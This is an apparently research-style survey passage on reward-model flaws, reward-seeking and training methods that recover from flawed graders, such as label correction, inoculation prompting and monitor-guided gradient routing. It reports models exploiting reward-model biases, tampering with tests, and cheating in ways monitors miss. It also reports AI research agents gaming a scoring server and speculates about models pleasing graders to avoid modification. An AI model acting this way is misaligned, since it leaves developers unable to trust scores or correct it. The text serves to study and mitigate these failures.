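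The model exploited errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Suppose the documents describe ten errors in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and training rewards the model for exploiting eight of them. A model that had learned to do whatever reward models rate highly would exploit all ten, while one that had learned eight separate habits would have no reason to exploit the other two.

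The result shows that a model can learn a concept of its grader and use it to choose its behaviour. Marty and colleagues' compression account suggests why training might favour such a concept. Once a model knows the list of errors, "do what reward models like" explains every rewarded behaviour, while separate habits each need their own description. The account also predicts that a model is more likely to form separate habits if training rewards only one or two errors, or if the model doesn't know that the errors have anything in common.

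Anthropic repeated the procedure in December 2025 on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using the same documents about 52 reward-model biases. It reports that attempts to expose the model's objective through conversation alone fail, which makes the model hard to audit with standard techniques. Asking a model about its objective may therefore reveal little, even when its developers know what the objective is.

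But a model deliberately built to show this effect is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces it. The developers supplied the list of errors, presented them all as facts about reward models and then rewarded the model for using them. In ordinary training, a model has to work out a grader's errors from its rewards or recall them from pretraining. Recall is plausible for well-known errors, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, because researchers have published a lot about them. It is much less plausible for a pattern that nobody had noticed, such as OpenAI's goblins, which can be explained well enough as a habit.

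Training on documents about an error can also change a model's behaviour without any reward. A developer who repeats the experiment should therefore also test a copy trained on the documents but not on the exploits. The effect of the rewards is the difference between the two copies' behaviour on the held-out errors.

### Whether reward becomes the model's aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't assume a model trained with rewards will come to want them. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever produced an action, but the model needn't observe the reward or have any concept of it. If an agent earns a reward for collecting coins, training strengthens the internal processes that led it to the coins. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if the agent has them and they help to produce rewarded actions. A model can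 also overoptimise a reward without thinking about it.

The argument doesn't settle whether training could select for reward-seeking. The covariance formula for how traits spread helps show when it would. On tasks where reward-seeking and trying to do what the developer intended earn the same score, neither has an advantage. If reward-seeking scores higher on 5% of tasks, by the same amount each time, the pressure towards it is a twentieth of what it would be if it scored higher on all of them. A more accurate grader thus reduces the pressure, but may not remove it, because thinking about how somebody will check an answer could also help a model earn legitimate rewards, for instance by making it test unusual inputs.

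Today's language models have also been trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before this training starts, and coding tasks often contain obvious signs of how they are scored. Turner's condition that thoughts about reward must occur is therefore easy to meet. In their follow-up, Højmark and colleagues argue that whenever a model sees that the rewarded behaviour conflicts with the intended one, and is right about what is rewarded, training reinforces choosing the rewarded behaviour. They also point out that developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. On this view, the o3 results are compatible with Turner's argument, because reward shaped a disposition to follow the grader without anyone having to assume that it would.

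It is unclear how general that disposition is. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and a model might reason about graders in coding environments while relying on ordinary habits in conversation. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could. The commenter thinks o3 is motivated to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, and that this probably doesn't carry over to others. The promise experiment counts against the simplest version of that explanation. A model motivated only to finish its task would have broken its promise whatever the grader rewarded, but the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when the grader rewarded honesty. But the model may have treated the grader's preferences as the definition of the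 task. In that case, it was trying to meet the standard it thought applied, and might not seek reward elsewhere.

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that beliefs about the grader have had a modest effect so far. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representations of grader awareness in training environments with a high risk of exploitation, the model earned less reward, so the representations influenced its behaviour. But the changes were mostly to habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

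Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on the current task, while another model might please graders to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both would show the same grader gap. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues' follow-up proposes changing a different belief, which is whether graders can affect the model's ability to achieve its long-term goals. A model that values approval for its own sake should keep trying to please a powerless grader, while one that pleases graders to serve a later goal should stop.

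## Training choices that recover more than a flawed grader knows

A developer who discovers that a grader is biased, or that a model is trying to please it, may have no better grader to switch to. But the same flawed labels can produce quite different models depending on how training uses them. Some methods need only the labels, while others also require the developer to predict which labels are wrong, describe the grader's bias in words, or detect some of the bad outputs that the grader rewards.

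### When only the labels are available

A student stronger than its supervisor has usually learned something about the task in pretraining, and training can use this knowledge to estimate which labels are correct. The confidence loss is a simple way to do this. In April 2026 Anthropic published a much broader search for such methods, in which AI agents did most of the research.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a chat model with half a billion parameters to supervise a four-billion-parameter student in predicting which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing their findings. Their best method reached 0.97,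 at a cost of about $18,000.

The score of 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they also used test scores to guide their search. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. On a mathematics task, one agent ignored the supervisor and always chose the most common answer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the researchers disqualified entries when they detected this kind of gaming.

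Even without cheating, searching over many methods inflates the winning score. A follow-up on other alignment problems, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that its best result is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. Luck can't explain the whole result, though, because the methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and a much larger model.

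Several of the agents' methods in the April study assess each label by how well it fits what the student already represents. One, with a PGR of 0.93, finds a direction in the student's internal activity that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. It trains mostly on labels that agree with this direction, then adjusts the student to give confident answers that don't depend on the order of the replies. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps half the labels, giving priority to those that a simple classifier can predict from the student's internal representations and that match the labels of similar examples. This should remove isolated mistakes, but it could also favour systematic errors, which are predictable too.

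### Correcting labels with Bayes' rule

A third method, EM Posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. Instead of discarding doubtful labels, it replaces each label with a probability:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders, and average its answers.
2. Estimate the supervisor's error rates, which can differ from item to item. They depend on the supervisor's confidence, the student's average answer, how much that answer varies with the wording, and whether the two models agree. The fitted rates are those that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
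3. Combine the student's answer with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule, and soften the result where it is uncertain.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new predictions to re-estimate the error rates, and correct the labels again. The method does this twice.

Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. On items like this one, the supervisor is estimated to choose B 30% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. Then

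$$P(\text{A better} \mid \text{label B}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.24}{0.36} \approx 0.67$$

The student therefore trains on a target of 67% for A, although the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor were more reliable, choosing B only 5% of the time when A is better and 90% of the time when B is better, the same calculation would give A only 18%, and the target would favour B, as the supervisor did.

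The student's odds are 4 to 1 for A, and the first supervisor's label gives odds of 2 to 1 for B. The correction overturns a label only if the student's odds are stronger than the label's. A student that gives A a probability of 50% therefore can't overturn any label. With the first supervisor's label, the corrected probability of A is one third, so the student trains on a softened version of the same label.

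Something like this seems to have happened when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They had only asked it to choose A or B in one token, so letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which scored well below 0.97. They report no production trial of the top-scoring method.

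The researchers tested the top method on two new tasks, allowing changes only to its settings. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, where the best human-tuned method scored about half as much. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

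Estimating the supervisor's error rates without correct labels is also risky. Suppose a supervisor chooses A on 60% of items. It may be perfect, if A really is better 60% of the time. Or A and B may each be better half the time, and the supervisor may choose A in 80% of the cases where A is better and 40% of those where B is. The labels alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which a developer can correct for labellers' errors. If the developer knows the error rates, they can correct a label as long as the labeller's rate of saying yes depends on the true answer. If the rates are unknown, two informative labellers can suffice, provided the items fall into two groups with different shares of yes answers. There are then six unknowns, which are two error rates for each labeller and the share of yes answers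 in each group. A pair of yes/no labels has four possible combinations, and their frequencies add up to 1, so each group supplies three independent numbers. Together the two groups supply the six numbers needed. The developer still has to know which way round the labels are, since swapping every yes and no would fit the data just as well.

This count assumes that the labellers make their mistakes independently. In EM Posterior, the student in effect acts as the second labeller, and AI models often share errors. Suppose A is better, but the student gives it only a 20% chance of being better and the supervisor again chooses B. The correction lowers A's probability to 11%, which is further from the truth than the student's own estimate. Label correction therefore reinforces errors that the two models share, although it can remove errors that only the supervisor makes.

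### Learning from the difference between two weak models

A weak supervisor may have learned a useful skill even if it is worse than the student overall. Copying its answers would pass on its weaknesses along with the skill. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, try to separate them by comparing the supervisor with a weaker model, such as an earlier version of itself. They build a training target for each next token:

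$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,(z_{+} - z_{-})$$

Here *z* is a model's score for each possible token before it is converted to a probability. The subscripts + and − mark the better and worse of the two weak models. *z*<sub>student</sub> comes from a frozen copy of the original student, and α controls how much of the difference to add. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards the target.

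Suppose the next token is either right or wrong, and a positive score means that a model gives the right one a higher probability. A small model scores −2 before specialised training and −0.5 afterwards, and the untrained student scores −1. All three scores favour the wrong token, but training raised the small model's score by 1.5. With α = 1, adding that gain to the student's score gives a target of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which favours the right token. Copying the specialised model would have moved the student only to −0.5.

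Yu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter student using the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The student's average on four competition benchmarks rose from 17.0% to 51.8%, compared with 48.8% for the specialised small model and 46.5% for a student that imitated that model directly. On code, the student scored slightly below the specialised model. When the difference came from ordinary models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both weaker than the student, the student's mathematics score rose only to 23.0%.

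Subtraction cancels what the two weak models have in common, including shared errors, and keeps what the better one gained from its training. If a flawed grader provided that training, the difference includes any preference learned from the grader, so the student will probably learn it too.

### Filtering by predicted reliability

A developer may lack correct labels for a task but have them for a similar one. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use those labels to learn when to trust the supervisor. The supervisor answers questions from the labelled task, and a small network learns to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity at the last token, whether each answer is right. The supervisor then labels the new task, the network scores those labels, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

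The table gives students' accuracy in percent with equal numbers of labels from each source. Random labels are the supervisor's labels on an unfiltered sample:

| Task | Supervisor and student | Untrained | Random labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo 2, 1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
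| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2, 1B and 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering helped most where the student gained little from unfiltered labels, as with the larger OLMo model on general knowledge. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score. By that measure, random labels recovered 12% of the possible gain in the OLMo case, and trusted labels recovered 96%. PGR starts from the supervisor's score, which was only 43.1%, and would be 0.83 and 0.99 for the same results. A high PGR can therefore come mostly from what the student could do before training. On mathematics, training on unfiltered labels already produced most of the improvement, and filtering added between 0.6 and 2.4 points across the pairs tested.

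Surprisingly, the Qwen student scored higher on chess when trained on trusted labels than on correct ones. Most of the difference came from which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but used the dataset's answers, the student still scored 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but easiness alone can't explain the gain, because a student trained on a random sample with the same mix of difficulty scored only 35.9%. About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the dataset's answers, and the chess program Stockfish often rated the trusted moves higher. When each student supervised a larger one, the final student in the chain, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 48.2%.

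For chess, however, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on other puzzles from the same collection, so they had correct labels for the task. For general knowledge and mathematics, the filter worked on new datasets with the same format. It became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess, so a developer can't assume that a filter trained on exam questions will work on essays.

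To choose how many labels to keep, the developer can check a small sample from the new task. If *n* of the checked labels have trust scores above a threshold and a share *r̂* of them are wrong, the true error rate above that threshold is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If 4% of the checked labels are wrong and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7.9% with 1,000 checked labels and about 16% with 100. In one test, a threshold chosen to keep errors below 10% retained 16.1% of the labels. The formula covers a single threshold fixed in advance, so the guarantee weakens if the developer tries many thresholds and picks the one that keeps the most labels.

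Even a few wrong labels in the trusted set can do harm if they all favour the same kind of answer. The student may learn that preference, as Hahm and colleagues' reward model did with the word "AI". The developer should therefore read the wrong labels as well as count them.

### Describing the grader in the prompt

A developer who knows what kind of bias the grader has can mention it in the prompt. In evaluation-conditioned training, Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. The description changes from example to example, so the model can learn how the rewarded answer depends on the evaluator. After training, they prompt the model with a description of an evaluator without the bias, a kind of evaluator that never appeared in the training data.

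Harris and colleagues' first experiment used political writing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each prompt describing the article's viewpoint. At test time, the prompt asked for an unbiased viewpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether pairs of responses treated opposite sides of an issue equally well. It rated 49.8% of pairs even-handed after ordinary training on the same articles and 64.8% after training with the descriptions. When they shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the articles, the figure was 49.4%, so the extra text alone didn't help.

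But before any of this training, the model had been even-handed on 82.0% of pairs, though it also refused more often. The descriptions avoided a little under half of the damage that the biased articles did. Not training the model would have avoided all of it, so the method is worth using only if the model also learns something valuable from the biased data, which this experiment didn't measure. The judge also came from the same model family as the writer of the training articles, and may have favoured that writer's style.

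The second experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5 7B saw a simple addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for pointing out the mistake and *s* for agreeing, where *s* was the grader's "suggestibility". The prompt stated the value of *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and was zero at test time.

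The model agreed with wrong answers 47.9% of the time after training without descriptions and 21.6% of the time after training with them. The second figure is an average over nine training runs, three of which failed to overcome the model's original sycophancy. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six must have averaged about 9%. A developer would need some correctly labelled examples to tell whether a given run had failed.

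The reward formula makes this a fairly easy test. Honesty earns a higher reward than agreement whenever *s* is below 1, so a model that reads the descriptions gets a correct incentive for part of its training. It only has to continue the same behaviour when *s* is 0. Without the descriptions, if values of *s* are spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer earns an average reward of 1, the same as correcting it. Harris and colleagues didn't test the harder case of a grader that rewards agreement more than honesty however strict its description.

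### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the prompt describes the unwanted behaviour rather than the grader. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a request for this behaviour to each training prompt, train on the flawed answers as usual, and remove the request afterwards. For example, the prompt for a programming problem might ask for code that passes the given test but fails on other inputs.

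This probably works because training changes a model less when the model already expects the answer. Suppose a model gives a cheating solution a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 50% when asked to cheat. Its loss on that solution is 4.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The instruction accounts for most of the cheating, so training puts less pressure on the model to cheat by default.

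In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B only on solutions that hard-coded the expected result. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples. Unrelated instructions did much worse, so changing the prompt alone can't explain the result. In other experiments, the method reduced sycophancy, toxicity and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

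The developer can test candidate prompts before training, because prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour in the untrained model usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. This test failed for Qwen 2 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions and so didn't cheat when asked.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can matter a lot. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Most prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. A developer whose prompt describes a related behaviour may therefore suppress that behaviour instead of the intended one. Preliminary results also suggest that protection weakens with longer training.

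The model may still have learned the behaviour but not show it under ordinary prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that described them as malicious and evil. The models behaved well with normal prompts, but a prompt calling them evil easily brought out misaligned behaviour, and even a prompt about writing secure code did so to some extent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. It also cites work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

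Evaluation-conditioned training and inoculation prompting suit different graders. Evaluation-conditioned training requires a grader whose bias varies and descriptions that match the bias each time, so that the model can learn how the two are related and extrapolate. A single reward model that always favours long answers lacks this variation, but inoculation prompting can still be used there because it requires only one accurate description of the bad behaviour. Harris and colleagues leave a direct comparison to future work.

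### Confining what the model learns from detected cheating

A developer may lack a general description of the bad behaviour but have a monitor, a program or model that detects some examples of it. The developer can penalise the outputs it flags, but if the monitor misses some kinds of cheating, the penalty makes those kinds more rewarding relative to the ones it catches.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model that answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer scored 1, and each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" added 0.1. A monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently, since that still raised its score.

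Their method, GRAFT, leaves the score unchanged and uses the monitor to control where the model stores what it learns. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, called "retain" and "forget". Flagged outputs change only the forget neurons, at double strength, while all other outputs change both sets. After training, the developer deletes the forget neurons. They do some of the training with those neurons switched off, preferably on tasks that offer no way to cheat, so that the model works without them.

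The larger reinforcement learning experiment trained Qwen3 8B on a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model also returned the test that checked its solution, so it could tamper with the test. The monitor detected only tests that the model had rewritten to pass trivially. When this was penalised, the model stopped doing it and instead removed the rule against reusing numbers in about 26% of its attempts, so the monitor detected no cheating. Training with GRAFT reduced cheating from 4.7% of attempts to 1.6%, and raised the share of puzzles solved by about 16 percentage points in a version where cheating was impossible.

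This is weaker evidence that the method can remove undetected cheating than it appears, because undetected kinds hardly arose during GRAFT training. The model had found a detected way to cheat that earned just as much reward, so finding another would have added little. The method usefully prevented the other kinds from developing, but it didn't have to remove them.

Two other sets of experiments provide the evidence for removal. In some of six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, the policy kept producing undetected cheating throughout training, and deleting the forget neurons still suppressed it. The result depends on which kind of cheating the monitor catches. In an addition task with the same four filler words, the monitor detected "indeed" and missed answers that used only the others. Before training, it could detect about 81% of the cheating. When Ward and colleagues swapped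 the detected and undetected kinds, the final model cheated about 60% of the time. What the forget neurons had learned from the less common kind evidently didn't carry over to the more common one.

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When they then told the model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 test tasks, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30%. Zero out of 99 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Without that instruction, most methods had cheating rates below 5% and the comparison was inconclusive. The labelled examples were also a random sample, whereas a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of cheating repeatedly.

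There are two possible explanations for the removal of undetected cheating. The forget neurons may make all cheating more likely during training, so undetected examples are less surprising and change the retain neurons less, as in inoculation prompting. Alternatively, undetected examples may mainly strengthen cheating-related features already in the forget neurons. Ward and colleagues have only limited evidence for either explanation.

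GRAFT can also remove useful skills, because ordinary outputs change both sets of neurons and the developer later deletes one set. It also fails if the policy cheats on every attempt, since training then contains no honest solutions to reinforce. For this reason, a penalty did slightly better in one harder version of a sorting task. When only half the number puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting, a simpler method, did about as well as GRAFT on both cheating and puzzle-solving.

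### What each method needs

The experiments below use different models, tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. A developer can often combine methods, for example by filtering labels before adding an inoculation prompt, but would need correctly judged test examples to know whether the combination helped.

| Method | What the developer needs | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
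| Label correction | A student whose untrained answers are informative and whose errors differ from the supervisor's | PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, against 0.23 for human-tuned methods |
| Difference between weak models | Two weak models that differ in the desired skill | 51.8% on mathematics, against 48.8% for the specialised weak model |
| Trust functions | Correct labels for a task with the same format | 80.9% on general knowledge, against 81.2% with correct labels |
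| Evaluation-conditioned training | A grader whose bias varies, with accurate descriptions | Sycophancy of 21.6%, against 47.9%, with three of nine runs failing |
| Inoculation prompting | A precise description of the bad behaviour and a model that follows it | More correct programs than before training, after learning only from cheating solutions |
| GRAFT | A monitor that catches a substantial share of the bad outputs | Cheating in 1.6% of attempts, against about 26% with a penalty |

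## Checking solutions and behaviour the grader never specified

Any grader can reward good outputs that its makers never thought of, and a flawed one can also reward bad outputs that they overlooked. This happens because most graders apply a test instead of checking against a list of solutions, and training reinforces every output that passes.

Suppose a policy has to find two whole numbers whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. The checker only has to multiply them, so its writer need not have known the factors. But if the writer forgot to rule out 1, the answer "1 and 8,051" also passes and is much easier to find. The checker rewards this loophole as much as the solution the writer wanted.

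### What four graders let through

Graders differ in which valid solutions they reject and which invalid ones they accept:

| Grader | Valid solutions it may reject | Invalid solutions it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Correct proofs written in ordinary prose | Proofs of a formal statement that differs from the intended problem |
| Unit tests | Correct programs that break an unstated assumption in the tests | Programs that fail only on inputs nobody tested |
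| Marking scheme | Proofs that leave out a listed step because their method doesn't need it | Proofs that include every listed step but have a gap elsewhere |
| Learned judge | Correct answers unlike those it has learned to recognise | Wrong answers that look like good ones |

The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes measurements for most of these. An audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs produced 4,833 findings. Some statements were trivially true, which inflated scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowered them. An attacker allowed repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the unit tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. When a language model wrote new tests that were meant to be better, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

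Learned judges can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In another test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM is harder to exploit, but it would withhold reward from many valid solutions, and the training score would not show this.

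### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the classic example of learning from a test alone. It began with random play and used no human games, and its only outside feedback was who had won under the rules (Silver et al., *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win, and a search used these estimates to explore continuations and choose a better move. After the program played games against itself, training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the actual winner.

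After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many standard human move sequences and found new variations. Silver and colleagues trained a similar network on expert human games. This network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse, so agreement with experts would have been a poor measure of skill.

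Go is unusually well suited to this method. The rules define winning exactly, so the grader has no false positives. Games take little compute to play, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

### Training on marked proofs

Most tasks have no such rule for winning. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI grader marked the proofs.

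Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. For a problem that asks for a proof that a sequence eventually repeats, the scheme gives 1 point for a useful inequality, 4 for showing that the sequence stays bounded and 2 for showing that a bounded sequence of this kind must repeat. A proof that asserts the bound without proving it gets no credit for the conclusion. The scheme breaks the problem into steps, but a policy still has to find an argument for each.

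To choose a grader, Qu and colleagues used 438 solutions to 22 problems that people had already marked. They compared the marks after subtracting the average for each problem:

$$A_{ij} = r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i$$

Here *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the mark for solution *j* to problem *i*, and *r̄<sub>i</sub>* is the average mark for that problem. Suppose people give three proofs 7, 3 and 2 points, and the AI grader gives them 5, 1 and 0. The grader's marks are all two points too low, but both sets of marks differ from their averages by 3, −1 and −2, so its error on this measure is zero. The measure suits the training method, which also compares each answer with the average for its problem.

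The grader's average error ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 points across five prompts. The most accurate prompt instructed it to follow the marking scheme strictly and penalise missing steps. A similar prompt that presented the scheme as advice and explicitly allowed other methods had an error of 1.43. Strictness improved agreement with people overall, but it could also make the grader harsher on the rare valid proof that uses an unexpected method, and such cases would barely affect the average. On a second set of solutions, giving the grader a reference proof made it slightly less accurate.

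Qu and colleagues trained in two stages. The model first copied proofs from DeepSeek-Math-V2, which has 685 billion parameters, and then learned by reinforcement learning from the grader's marks. The table gives scores in percent on two benchmarks of proofs and one of final answers:

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4-billion-parameter model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
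| After copying proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With many attempts combined | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2, single attempt | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

Copying produced nearly all the improvement on the first benchmark, where reinforcement learning added only half a point. On the other two, reinforcement learning added 10 to 12 points, including on final-answer questions, which were not part of its training. Combining attempts took about 22 times as much text per problem.

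Gemini 3 Pro also marked both proof benchmarks and supplied the reference marks for the second test of the grader. If the policy had learned to exploit one of Gemini's weaknesses, these scores might not have revealed it. Qu and colleagues therefore had an experienced evaluator on their team read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator found no clear sign of reward hacking and agreed with the AI grader on most problems, although the AI occasionally gave higher marks. Their marks differed substantially on one problem, where the evaluator rejected a long computation because of an algebraic error and too many gaps.

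QED-Nano shows that a small model can learn to construct arguments by training on marks for its own attempts. It is weaker evidence that such training produces new ideas. The problems came from existing competitions and forums, the model tended to rely on heavy computation instead of structural insight, and Qu and colleagues removed problems that the original model never solved.

### Proofs that a computer can check

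Open problems are a stricter test of novelty, because there is no known solution for the model to copy. By late 2026, AI models had settled well-known open problems with proofs that computer checkers accepted. If the formal statement matches the intended problem, such a proof is correct and new to mathematics, even if the grader made errors during training. People still have to check the statement and its definitions, but not every step of the proof.

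These proofs are weaker evidence of what the grader contributed, because a solution can be new to every mathematician even if training only made the model more likely to find it. Developers have published little about how they trained the models, including which graders they used and how often the models could find similar arguments before training. Qu and colleagues similarly note that the training of the proprietary systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad remains largely undisclosed.

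### Success within *k* attempts

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem before reinforcement learning, researchers give it many attempts. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose training makes a model much better at problem A but causes it to lose the ability to solve problem B:

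| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 95.9% | 50% |

The trained model is 20 times as successful with one attempt, but the original solves almost twice as many problems with 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost no problems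 that the original could not.

The original models don't seem to have succeeded by lucky guessing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level questions that each model could solve. The original model gave at least one sound argument on 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but this test covered only two problems. In contrast, a student model that had copied a stronger model's reasoning did better than the original model at every *k*.

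The measure can't prove that a solution was absent. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so training can't make it write anything that was strictly impossible before. It is more useful to ask whether the trained model can find solutions in a practical number of attempts when the original model could not.

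### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, even a worthless grader might appear to help. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on whether answers were correct. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested a version in which each answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, whatever it contained. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

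One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that this explains its own results, because the datasets it used are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. Another explanation is that clipping, a common rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, may amplify habits the model already had. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

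*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on questions made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the model's accuracy on real held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Training must have brought out an ability the model already had, because neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn.

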